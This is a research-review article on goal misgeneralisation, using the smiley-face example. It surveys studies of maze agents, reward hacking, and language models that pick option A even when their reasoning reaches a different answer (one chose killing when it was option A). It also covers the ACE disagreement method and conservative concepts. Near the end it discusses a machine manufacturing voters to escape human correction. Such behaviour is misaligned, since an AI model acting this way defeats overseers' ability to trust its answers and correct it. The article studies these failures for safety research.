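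Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to learning from human judgements. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ for code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the labels instead contain errors that the system can learn to predict, then, under some further conditions, every fully capable system will predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct.

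A system trained on smiles could likewise learn to predict what the labeller would say about each picture. It would correctly reject the molecular smiley if the labeller would recognise it, but it would accept a good photograph of Yudkowsky's realistic miniature sculpture, because the photograph would fool the labeller.

### Where the smile example falls

The smile example includes several different failures, depending on who gives the feedback and what the machine does with it.

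| Version | Feedback in training | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A recogniser trained on photographs accepts the molecular smiley | Correct labels | The concept misgeneralises, but there is no goal yet |
| A machine with that recogniser as its reward makes molecular smileys | The recogniser's output, which counts smileys as smiles | Goal misspecification |
| A machine with a perfect smile recogniser as its reward wires people's faces | Correct about smiles, but the designer wanted happiness | Goal misspecification |
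| A machine that people reward directly, and always correctly, later makes molecular smileys | Correct rewards | Goal misgeneralisation |

In 2001, Hibbard proposed training a recogniser and then hard-wiring it into a more capable machine, so the molecular scenario combines two failures. First, the recogniser learns from correct labels but generalises wrongly. Second, its mistake becomes a fault in the machine's reward. A machine that makes molecular smileys is therefore doing exactly what its reward favours, unlike the agent that ran past the coin.

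Misspecification seems a better description of the machine's failure than goal misgeneralisation, because the recogniser stays inside the machine and would go on rewarding molecular smileys. The failure could be repaired by correcting the recogniser, which would correct the machine's reward, whereas the reward in CoinRun was already right. There is still a reasonable case for calling the failure goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation in terms of the feedback during training, and on that reading the failure would qualify, since the machine never made a molecular smiley in training and every reward it received was correct.

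The usual story also assumes that the machine will pursue whatever its recogniser rewards. The actor and critic in CoinRun suggest that it might not, since one part of a system can fail to learn what another part assigns high value to. A machine trained on a faulty recogniser could end up pursuing something other than smiles or molecular smileys that was correlated with reward during training. This would be a further case of misgeneralisation on top of the misspecified reward, and nobody could predict it by examining the recogniser alone.

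In a simpler example, people train a single machine by rewarding it, without error, each time it makes somebody smile. While the machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, the goals "make people smile" and "make things with curved mouths" may lead to the same behaviour. If it later becomes able to build molecular smileys and does so, it has misgeneralised its goal in the plain sense. Its trainers could correctly respond with the harshest possible penalty, but a machine that had finished learning might carry on anyway, as the agent did when it followed the anti-expert.

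The comparison with CoinRun is weakest for the recogniser on its own, because a classifier has no goal until something acts on its output. In the game, the agent's skill can be seen separately from its goal, since it jumps over the obstacles well while heading for the wrong place. A classifier only gives answers, and a wrong answer may come from a lack of skill or from a different definition of a smile. Langosco and colleagues note that these two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, which is why they chose games. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* is broad enough to include a classifier, since the classifier's answers may fit the task "accept curved mouths". But a photo-album program with that task doesn't look for more curved mouths or resist correction, so calling the task a goal adds little.

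### Which goal an agent learns

The lemma does not determine which of several possible goals a real training method will produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this for small agents in mazes. They were particularly interested in multi-stage training, because developers train large AI systems that way.

Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent saw the maze as an image. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, and the episode ended after 200 steps if it hadn't succeeded. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black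 objects, which gave 96 more agents. They left out blue at this stage because red and blue each use one colour channel of the image, so the results should be much the same. The main analysis covered all 108 agents.

The tests added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes. It had not been trained to handle two objects at once, so it could have behaved erratically.

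The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest, with 89.73% accuracy. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze, and excludes pairs where the agent had hardly any preference.

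#### Shape, colour and earlier goals

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the result depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

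This may partly explain why Langosco and colleagues found the opposite, with the agent choosing the yellow gem over the red line. A single test of one colour against one shape can favour either, even if models usually favour shape. The two studies also used different games and images, so neither establishes a general rule about colour and shape. The strength of individual features matters here, much as it did for the text classifiers that had to choose between language and code.

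Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, further training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature only weakly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the result considerably.

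#### A model of how the goals form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of following the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in an agent's network, the method follows only ten, written **w**, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features are a list **φ** with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

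v = **φ** · S**w**,

where S is a table of numbers that the researchers fit to the data once for all the agents. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v).

Simulated training raises this probability by changing **w** a little at a time. Each change goes in the direction that increases the value of the current goal, and the changes stop when that value reaches 1/τ, where τ is another fitted number, about 0.70. If **w** starts at zero, the value of any other object **φ′** at the end is

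v(**φ′**) = (1/τ) × (**φ′** · SSᵀ**φ**) / (**φ** · SSᵀ**φ**).

SSᵀ works as a table of similarities. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the network responds to each feature (8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds). The other entries show how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Putting the published entries into the equations gives the following values for each feature, assuming that **w** starts at zero and each stage runs until the changes stop.

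| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The table reproduces the main observations. An agent trained on a red cross learns to value crosses more than red, while one trained on a red diamond learns to value red more than diamonds. In the last row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so a red cross starts with a value of 0.60. Only the remaining 0.83 has to be learned, and part of that also goes to red. The cross ends up with little more than a third of the value it would have had without the earlier stage. The diamond's value hardly changes, since nothing in the second stage penalises it.

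Brown and Young measured the model's fit by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so zero would be a perfect fit. Guessing that every outcome is equally likely gave 0.368, and the model gave 0.151. Even fitting a separate score for every object and agent, which takes 7,152 numbers instead of the model's 57, gave 0.092. The model did almost as well on training sequences they had left out of the fitting, at 0.153. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages much better than chance, at 0.185 against 0.378.

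A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, at 0.204, so the earlier stages matter. But a version that used all the stages and ignored their order reached 0.153, nearly as good as the full model. Either the order effects are small overall or the model doesn't capture them well.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one game, and trained only one agent for each sequence. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit smiles. If a real smile needs both a curved mouth and a living face, a sum would be misleading, because a high enough value for the curve could make up for the lack of a living face.

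The persistence of early goals is probably the most important finding for the smile example. Trainers might correct a machine by teaching it a better goal later, as Hibbard came to prefer, and see it perform the new task well. But the machine could still value features of the old goal that the new training didn't affect. Later training that contained no molecular smileys or similar objects might do little to make the machine value them less.

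### A correct reward confounded with answer position

Language models can learn an unintended rule from correct rewards even when they can do the intended task. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They trained ten models from three families by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of these questions. In one version, the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. Every reward for a right answer was correct in both versions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers in varying positions.

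Many models trained on the first version learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. It got 67% right when trained with varied positions instead. Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, got 31% right after training on the first version and 82% with varied positions. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Since Llama 3.1-8B did not, size alone doesn't explain the difference.

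The models also wrote out their reasoning, which makes it possible to check whether they had simply become worse at maths. One question asked how much more one juice box cost than another. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the difference was $2, option D, and then answered A. A check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning found that this model did the same on 19% of the test questions. Another language model, asked to judge whether the reasoning supported the right answer, put the figure at 66%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the two measures gave only 0% and about 6% when the answer positions had varied in training.

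These cases fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation fairly well, because the model kept the ability it needed but used a different rule for its final choice. It is harder to say whether the smallest models had that ability, because their reasoning was often wrong. The training may also have encouraged the habit of choosing A. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the next they gave the letter before the reasoning, so they practised choosing A before working anything out.

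The preference for A spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and similar topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with varied positions. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had learned to choose by position and ignore the content of the options, rather than to favour murder. This result comes from a single prompt, and other models showed a much smaller effect or none.

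The researchers then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with varied answer positions. Some recovered almost completely, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. In two of its three training runs, it also chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. The new training had correctly rewarded answers that contradicted the rule, but only on maths questions.

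## Methods for finding and settling the ambiguity

More labels can correct an unintended rule, but someone has to know which cases to label, and a person sorting photographs of smiles is unlikely to think of molecular smiley faces. The learner might instead find the cases that its existing labels don't settle and refer them to a person.

### A test with faces and words

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) introduces a test of this ability called HappyFaces. Every picture shows a face with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled pictures, all the smiling faces have HAPPY and all the others have SAD. A second, unlabelled set includes all four combinations of expression and word. The learner must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one that sorts by expression and one that sorts by word. The labeller could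 have wanted either, since some people need a program that recognises emotions and others need one that reads text.

The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures where the word and the face conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, only a hundred of a thousand unlabelled pictures could help the learner separate the two features.

The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on new pictures, with equal numbers from each combination. Aligned AI warns that mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. For example, two classifiers score 0.75 if they get every matching picture right, which is half the total, and guess on the conflicting ones. Two classifiers that both read the word also score 0.75, because they are always right about the word and right about the expression half the time. The best early result was 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, which is 70% of the way from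 0.75 to a perfect score. Aligned AI had compared an existing method, DivDis, with two versions of its own method, which it had not yet published.

One reader asked how to stop competitors from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. Aligned AI responded by asking competitors not to, because cropping would use their own knowledge of what the two features are. Another reader said that a customer buying a safety product would want that knowledge built in. Both positions are reasonable, but only a method that works without this knowledge could help with a distinction nobody has thought of.

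Two of the four combinations have no label, so four rules fit the labels, including the two classifiers.

| Picture | By expression | By word | Both must be happy | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, SAD | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, SAD | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | sad | happy | sad | happy |

HappyFaces requires only the rules in the first two columns. They seem the most natural, and anyone who has both can build the other two from them.

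### How ACE trains two classifiers

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method for this kind of problem. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Its network has a shared body, which processes the picture, and two "heads", small classifiers that each give their own answer. Training repeats four steps:

1. Both heads practise on labelled pictures and learn to give the right labels.
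2. Both heads classify a batch of unlabelled pictures. Their answers differ slightly, if only because they started from different random values.
3. The program selects the pictures on which the heads already disagree most.
4. Training pushes the heads further apart on those pictures and leaves the other unlabelled pictures alone.

Let p₁(x) be the probability that the first head gives to "happy" for picture x, and p₂(x) the probability from the second head. The program scores each unlabelled picture by p₁(x)(1 − p₂(x)), the probability that the first head says happy and the second says sad. The k pictures with the highest scores form a set A. It then selects another k pictures, set B, by the opposite score, (1 − p₁(x))p₂(x). Leaving out adjustable weights, the quantity that training reduces is

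L = L_labels − (1/k) Σ_A [ln p₁(x) + ln(1 − p₂(x))] − (1/k) Σ_B [ln(1 − p₁(x)) + ln p₂(x)].

L_labels measures the errors of both heads on the labelled pictures. The other two terms shrink towards zero as the heads become more certain of opposite answers on the selected pictures.

Suppose the heads give a smiling face marked SAD probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 of being happy. Its score for set A is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42. A smiling face marked HAPPY might get 0.95 and 0.90, for a score of 0.095, so the program would probably select only the first picture. That picture adds −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6, or about 0.87, to the sum over A. If training moves its two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, this falls to about 0.10. The feature that slightly separated the heads on this picture will tend to separate them on similar ones too, and after many rounds one head may sort by expression and the other by word.

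The engineer has to choose k by assuming a minimum mix rate. In the experiments, each batch had 64 unlabelled pictures. With an assumed minimum of 10%, split equally between the two directions of disagreement, k is 3. The program starts with no selected pictures and gradually increases the number, so it doesn't force large disagreements before the heads have learned anything useful.

Daniels and colleagues also assume that human concepts have their boundaries where pictures are sparse, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. Pushing the heads to be confident moves their boundaries away from places where pictures are crowded. If the assumption holds, the heads are more likely to learn concepts that people recognise.

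### Choosing how much disagreement to demand

Two earlier methods, DivDis and D-BAT, also train classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data, but to different degrees. DivDis makes the classifiers statistically independent, so that one's answer gives no information about the other's. If each feature is present in half the pictures, independent answers differ half the time, so DivDis suits a mix rate of 50%. D-BAT penalises every agreement on the unlabelled pictures, so it suits a mix rate of 100%.

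At a mix rate of 10%, a perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on 90% of the unlabelled pictures. D-BAT would penalise this correct pair for each agreement, and DivDis would penalise it because the two classifiers' predictions are too closely related. ACE gives the pair no penalty as long as the assumed minimum rate of disagreement is not above the true rate in either direction. Training may still not find the correct pair, because other pairs can also have no penalty.

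Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. One dataset was the combination of digits and vehicles from the experiments on simplicity bias. In another, the labelled pictures showed only blond women and dark-haired men. With an assumed minimum mix rate of 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was 10% and less well as that rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. DivDis and D-BAT did best at the rates they were suited to.

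The paper gives exact accuracies for Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land and water backgrounds. This test was easier in one way, because the labelled pictures included some birds against the wrong background. The labels gave only the kind of bird. The last column shows the bird classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
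|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE recognised birds better than DivDis, but the difference was small compared with the variation in DivDis's results. ACE was clearly better at learning the background as a separate concept, but only with the higher assumed minimum. D-BAT's bird accuracy varied so much that its average is a poor guide to the result of a single run.

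An engineer with no labels for the new pictures doesn't know their mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many assumed minimums for the rate and watching the loss on held-back pictures, which should rise sharply once the assumed minimum exceeds the true rate. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on realistic ones. But they chose the cut-off for a "sharp" rise knowing the true mix rates and test results, so the method might work less well on a new problem.

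The second limitation they admit is more serious for the smile example. The heads can produce the required disagreement using an irrelevant feature, provided that both still get the labelled pictures right. One head might sort by expression on most pictures but reverse its answer whenever the person wears a hat. The loss does not distinguish a sensible disagreement from a silly one, so the result still depends on the network's inductive bias.

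Some evidence suggests that ACE works outside picture sorting. In one test, sensors indicate whether a diamond is still in a vault, but a thief may have tampered with them. The sensors are always right in the trusted training data, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors indicate it is there" fit equally well. ACE learned to tell real successes from faked ones about as well as the best method tested. It fell further behind that method on a similar test with short stories, though it beat simpler methods there. The best method also used disagreements between individual sensors, which ACE did not need. Aligned AI partly funded the research and employs some of the researchers, and the method has a patent pending, so independent tests would be valuable.

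### Asking a person to choose

When two heads disagree about a picture, a person can choose between them by labelling it. If the picture shows an unsmiling face marked HAPPY and the person labels it "sad", the expression head is right. Aligned AI points out that this uses the person's time better than ordinary requests for labels, because the answer applies to every picture on which the heads disagree. The labeller also doesn't have to think of the distinction beforehand, whereas someone who names the intended feature in a prompt does. In the tank experiment, Leask and colleagues found that the two most extreme disagreements were enough to show what each classifier had learned.

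A single answer is enough only if the intended concept is either the smile or the marking. The HappyFaces table lists four rules, and answering "sad" for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY fits both the rule that the face must smile and the rule that both features must be happy. A second question, about a smiling face marked SAD, would settle which of the four rules the person wants.

The number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If each answer eliminates half the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to pick one from a thousand. Occasional mistakes are manageable. If a person answers wrongly one time in ten and the two heads started out equally likely, one answer makes the favoured head nine times as likely as the other, and a second answer in its favour makes it 81 times as likely. But this assumes the mistakes are independent. If the person mistakes a realistic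 sculpture in a photograph for a human, showing the photograph again won't help.

Producing the candidates is harder. Two heads can disagree in two ways, but ten can disagree in 2^10 − 2 = 1,022. Daniels and colleagues trained only two heads in all their experiments. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses an example to show how many features even a simple picture has. One class shows a zero above another zero, and the other shows a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use the upper left curve of one zero or any of hundreds of other pieces. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, a classifier that uses the top digit will disagree with one that uses the bottom digit. If they include digits with their left and right halves exchanged, classifiers that use other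 features will disagree. The unlabelled data therefore determine which candidates a method can find.

Choosing a head doesn't improve it, so even the right candidate can be a poor classifier. In the Waterbirds test, ACE's bird head, the correct choice, still misclassified about 7% of images on average and 29% in the worst combination of bird and background.

#### The molecular smiley

ACE needs unlabelled cases that separate "curved mouth" from "curved mouth on a human face", such as pictures of dolls, statues and cartoons. If the labeller said that a smiling doll didn't count, ACE would select the head that required a human face. That head would probably reject a molecular smiley as well, even if the unlabelled cases didn't include a picture of one.

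Ordinary photographs may contain too few such cases. If one unlabelled picture in 10,000 shows a doll, fewer than 1% of 64-picture batches will include a doll. If ACE is set to assume that at least 10% of pictures are ambiguous, it would still select six from every batch and train the heads to disagree about them, probably over hats or lighting. Someone could add pictures of smiling objects to the unlabelled set. They would need to suspect that non-human smiles matter, but they would not need to have thought of a molecular smile.

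The equal division between the two directions of disagreement is also wrong for this case. The narrower rule requires a curved mouth on a human face, while the broader one requires only a curved mouth, so in every true disagreement the broader rule accepts the picture and the narrower one rejects it. Daniels and colleagues handled the same pattern in the diamond test by training for disagreement in that direction only, but they could do so because they knew how the two concepts were related.

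If the labeller wants happy people, neither candidate is the intended concept. A person asked about the doll would choose the human rule, but that rule would still accept the wired faces in Yudkowsky's second scenario. Finding a candidate that matches happiness would require cases where people smile without being happy, and the person answering would need to know how they felt. The question about the molecular smiley is easy to answer, as long as it says what the object is.

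Aligned AI hoped eventually to detect an ambiguity from a single image, including an image that a machine has only predicted. This would suit the smile example well, because a machine considering whether to build molecular smileys would have to predict what they would be like. If its two concepts classified the prediction differently, it could ask before building any. ACE as tested needs many unlabelled examples, and nobody has shown that it works from one. The machine would also have to be designed to wait for the answer.

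### Accepting only what is close to known examples

A designer could also avoid the question by making the learner cautious. The Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the learner look for a rule that is simple and also accepts as few things as possible. In its first example, someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, since it accepts only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" accepts only seven. A rule that accepts only the four given numbers is the most conservative, but it is just a list and can't be used to find a fifth instance.

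This caution can exclude examples that the person meant to include. If the person meant odd numbers, both conservative rules wrongly exclude 21 and every odd number above it. If the person meant primes, they wrongly exclude 23. A conservative smile recogniser would similarly reject some real smiles on faces unlike those in its photographs, such as the badly burned face that Yudkowsky described to Legg. This fault would be annoying and perhaps insulting in a photo album, but it matters less for a machine that has to produce something, because the machine can choose from the examples it does accept.

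Arbital argues for conservatism using the example of a machine that has to cook a burrito. Ordinary training on five burritos and five other objects gives the machine no reason to learn that a burrito must not be poisonous. Someone could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the machine might still use ricin, and after a second correction it might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative rule, the trainer only has to show burritos that happen to be safe, because a burrito with any kind of poison would be unlike them. The same reasoning would exclude the molecular smiley without anyone having to think of it, because no smile in the examples was microscopic or made by a machine.

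A commenter on the article thought this could be done by counting a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. With those weights, a classifier should accept an uncertain case only if it is more than 100/101 (about 99%) likely to be a real instance. But the heavier penalty alone does not help with the smile. Neither "curved mouth" nor "curved mouth and human" makes any false positives on the labelled photographs, so the penalty is zero for both. The learner needs a penalty for accepting more kinds of things, including kinds that appear in no photograph.

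It also needs a suitable measure of closeness. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a picture, and so can a person and a good sculpture. Arbital therefore proposes applying the rule to the objects that cause the pictures rather than to the pictures. The machine must already have a model of the world that includes poison, size and life, and two cases that a person considers very different must be far apart in that model.

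For a machine that acts, Arbital adds conservative planning, which means preferring methods that resemble familiar ones. To make a burrito, the machine would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build it with nanotechnology. In Arbital's smile example, the results could still be horrible, because the machine might give people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing a new one. The article calls this closer to the intended goal than molecular smileys, but does not claim that it solves the problem.

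Strong optimisation could also find an extreme case inside a narrow boundary. Arbital considers treating a case as exceptional if it is the only accepted one with a special property the machine was looking for. But everything the machine plans has the special property of being planned by the machine, so a literal version of the rule might forbid every plan. The more practical suggestion is for the machine to report unusual steps to a person before taking them. That person would easily see the problem with a plan to make molecular smileys, but might not notice what was wrong with a long plan made of familiar steps.

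Christiano (2016) objected in a comment on Arbital that the proposal combined two problems. The first is getting a machine to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intended, which he had little hope for. The second assumes an actual process that could decide, given enough time, whether something was a burrito, and the machine only has to avoid mistakes in predicting its decision. He thought the second problem needed little special work. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a machine rewarded for producing burritos can learn it and make only clear cases. This seems right, but it depends heavily on having such a process. For smiles, that process would have to be people who inspect each new product and know how it was made.

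#### Combining candidates cautiously

Conservatism can also be applied to a set of candidates like those from ACE. Another Arbital comment suggests keeping probabilities for different meanings of "burrito" and making the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Suppose a machine gives "curved mouth" a probability of 0.8 and "curved mouth and human" a probability of 0.2. A molecular smiley then has an 80% chance of being a smile, but an ordinary human smile is certain to be one because it fits both rules, so the machine should make ordinary smiles. It reaches this answer without asking anyone, even though it gives the wrong concept the higher probability. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't obvious to him that maximising this probability was the same as being conservative. The two differ if all the candidates share a mistake, since the machine will then be certain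 of a wrong answer.

Armstrong's interview mentions a softer combination, in which the machine adds the logarithms of the values that the candidates give to an outcome. Logarithms grow more slowly as a number gets larger, so the sum drops sharply if the machine ignores one candidate completely. In the earlier example, a machine has a million units of energy, and a real smile takes one unit while a molecular smiley takes a billionth of a unit. The broad concept counts both kinds, and the narrow one counts only real smiles. The sum of the two logarithms is highest when the machine spends almost exactly half its energy on each kind, making half a million real smiles and 500 trillion molecular smileys. This is far better than making no real smiles, but it still spends half the energy on smileys that nobody wanted. A strict rule requiring both concepts to accept every product would have produced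 a million real smiles.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, pointed out that a compromise is impossible when candidates are direct opposites. For example, suppose someone wants a high bank balance, but under one candidate concept this preference reverses when an unrelated computer record reaches a certain length. Armstrong answered that, without evidence for the reversal, a learner should ignore such candidates, as people ignore "grue". He also called the conservative combination a placeholder rather than a complete method. Ignoring such candidates is sensible, but it again depends on the learner having a bias that matches human judgement of which changes are relevant.

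### Continued correction by people

A boundary that people settle today may need to move later. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police machine that still used this definition would arrest surgeons for performing heart transplants. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always occurred together, until medicine made it possible for one to occur without the others. Franklin and colleagues conclude that a system has to keep learning while people use it.

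Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion almost twenty years earlier. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) set out the revised design that he later defended against Yudkowsky. The design has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises as human agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first recognises. Hibbard thought a fixed recogniser would be less safe because the world would keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were influencing it.

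He made other changes to prevent bad results. The machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it wouldn't choose immediate pleasure that led to later misery. It would give more weight to relieving unhappiness than to making happy people happier. It might keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible value, so that it gained nothing from the death of an unhappy person. He left the details to a political process, because he expected that companies and governments would otherwise give machines their own values.

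In his first reply, on Hibbard's web page in June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He later used the example of chirping molecular speakers to raise the smiley problem again, this time for human agreement.

The objection is sound, but the failure would be less direct than the example suggests. In Hibbard's design, the processes that act on the world are rewarded for recognised happiness, while separate processes that don't act are rewarded for agreement. The acting processes therefore gain nothing directly from approval, but they could benefit indirectly if the speakers approved a definition of happiness that was easy to satisfy. A machine that plans for future reward would then have an incentive to build speakers that agreed molecular smileys were happy people.

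The design is also circular in a way that could make an early mistake permanent, because the recogniser is trained on the agreement of those it already recognises as human. Suppose it decides by majority and comes to accept loudspeakers as humans. Slightly more than eight billion loudspeakers would outvote the world's roughly eight billion people, who could then no longer correct the mistake by disagreeing. A machine that could make 500 trillion smileys could easily make that many loudspeakers.

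The circle could also protect people if the recogniser started with the right members. If existing members had to approve each new kind of member before it could vote, they would reject the speakers. Hibbard did not specify such a rule, and Yudkowsky did not consider one. The rule would still require a reliable way to tell which votes came from people and whether anyone had deceived or threatened them.

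Yudkowsky's claim that the designs do not differ in any relevant way is therefore too strong. A fixed recogniser that accepts a drawing of a smiley will always accept it, whereas people can correct the 2004 version as soon as they notice the mistake. Correction is especially useful for mistakes that are visible early and cause little damage. People cannot rely on it for the molecular smiley, which they might not see until it is too late, unless the machine had to describe its plans and wait for approval.

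In his email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard wrote that his revised ideas were more likely to produce a friendly machine, but that he didn't think anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever. He also said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

People could give a considered answer about molecular smileys whenever somebody asked. They would find it harder to judge changes in themselves. Hibbard expected that humans might one day take other physical forms and wanted the machine to keep recognising them as human. Some people are unsure about such cases, and a machine that had lived among them for years could influence their views. Its trainers would then need a record of what people had said before that influence began, and would have to decide how much weight to give the older answers.
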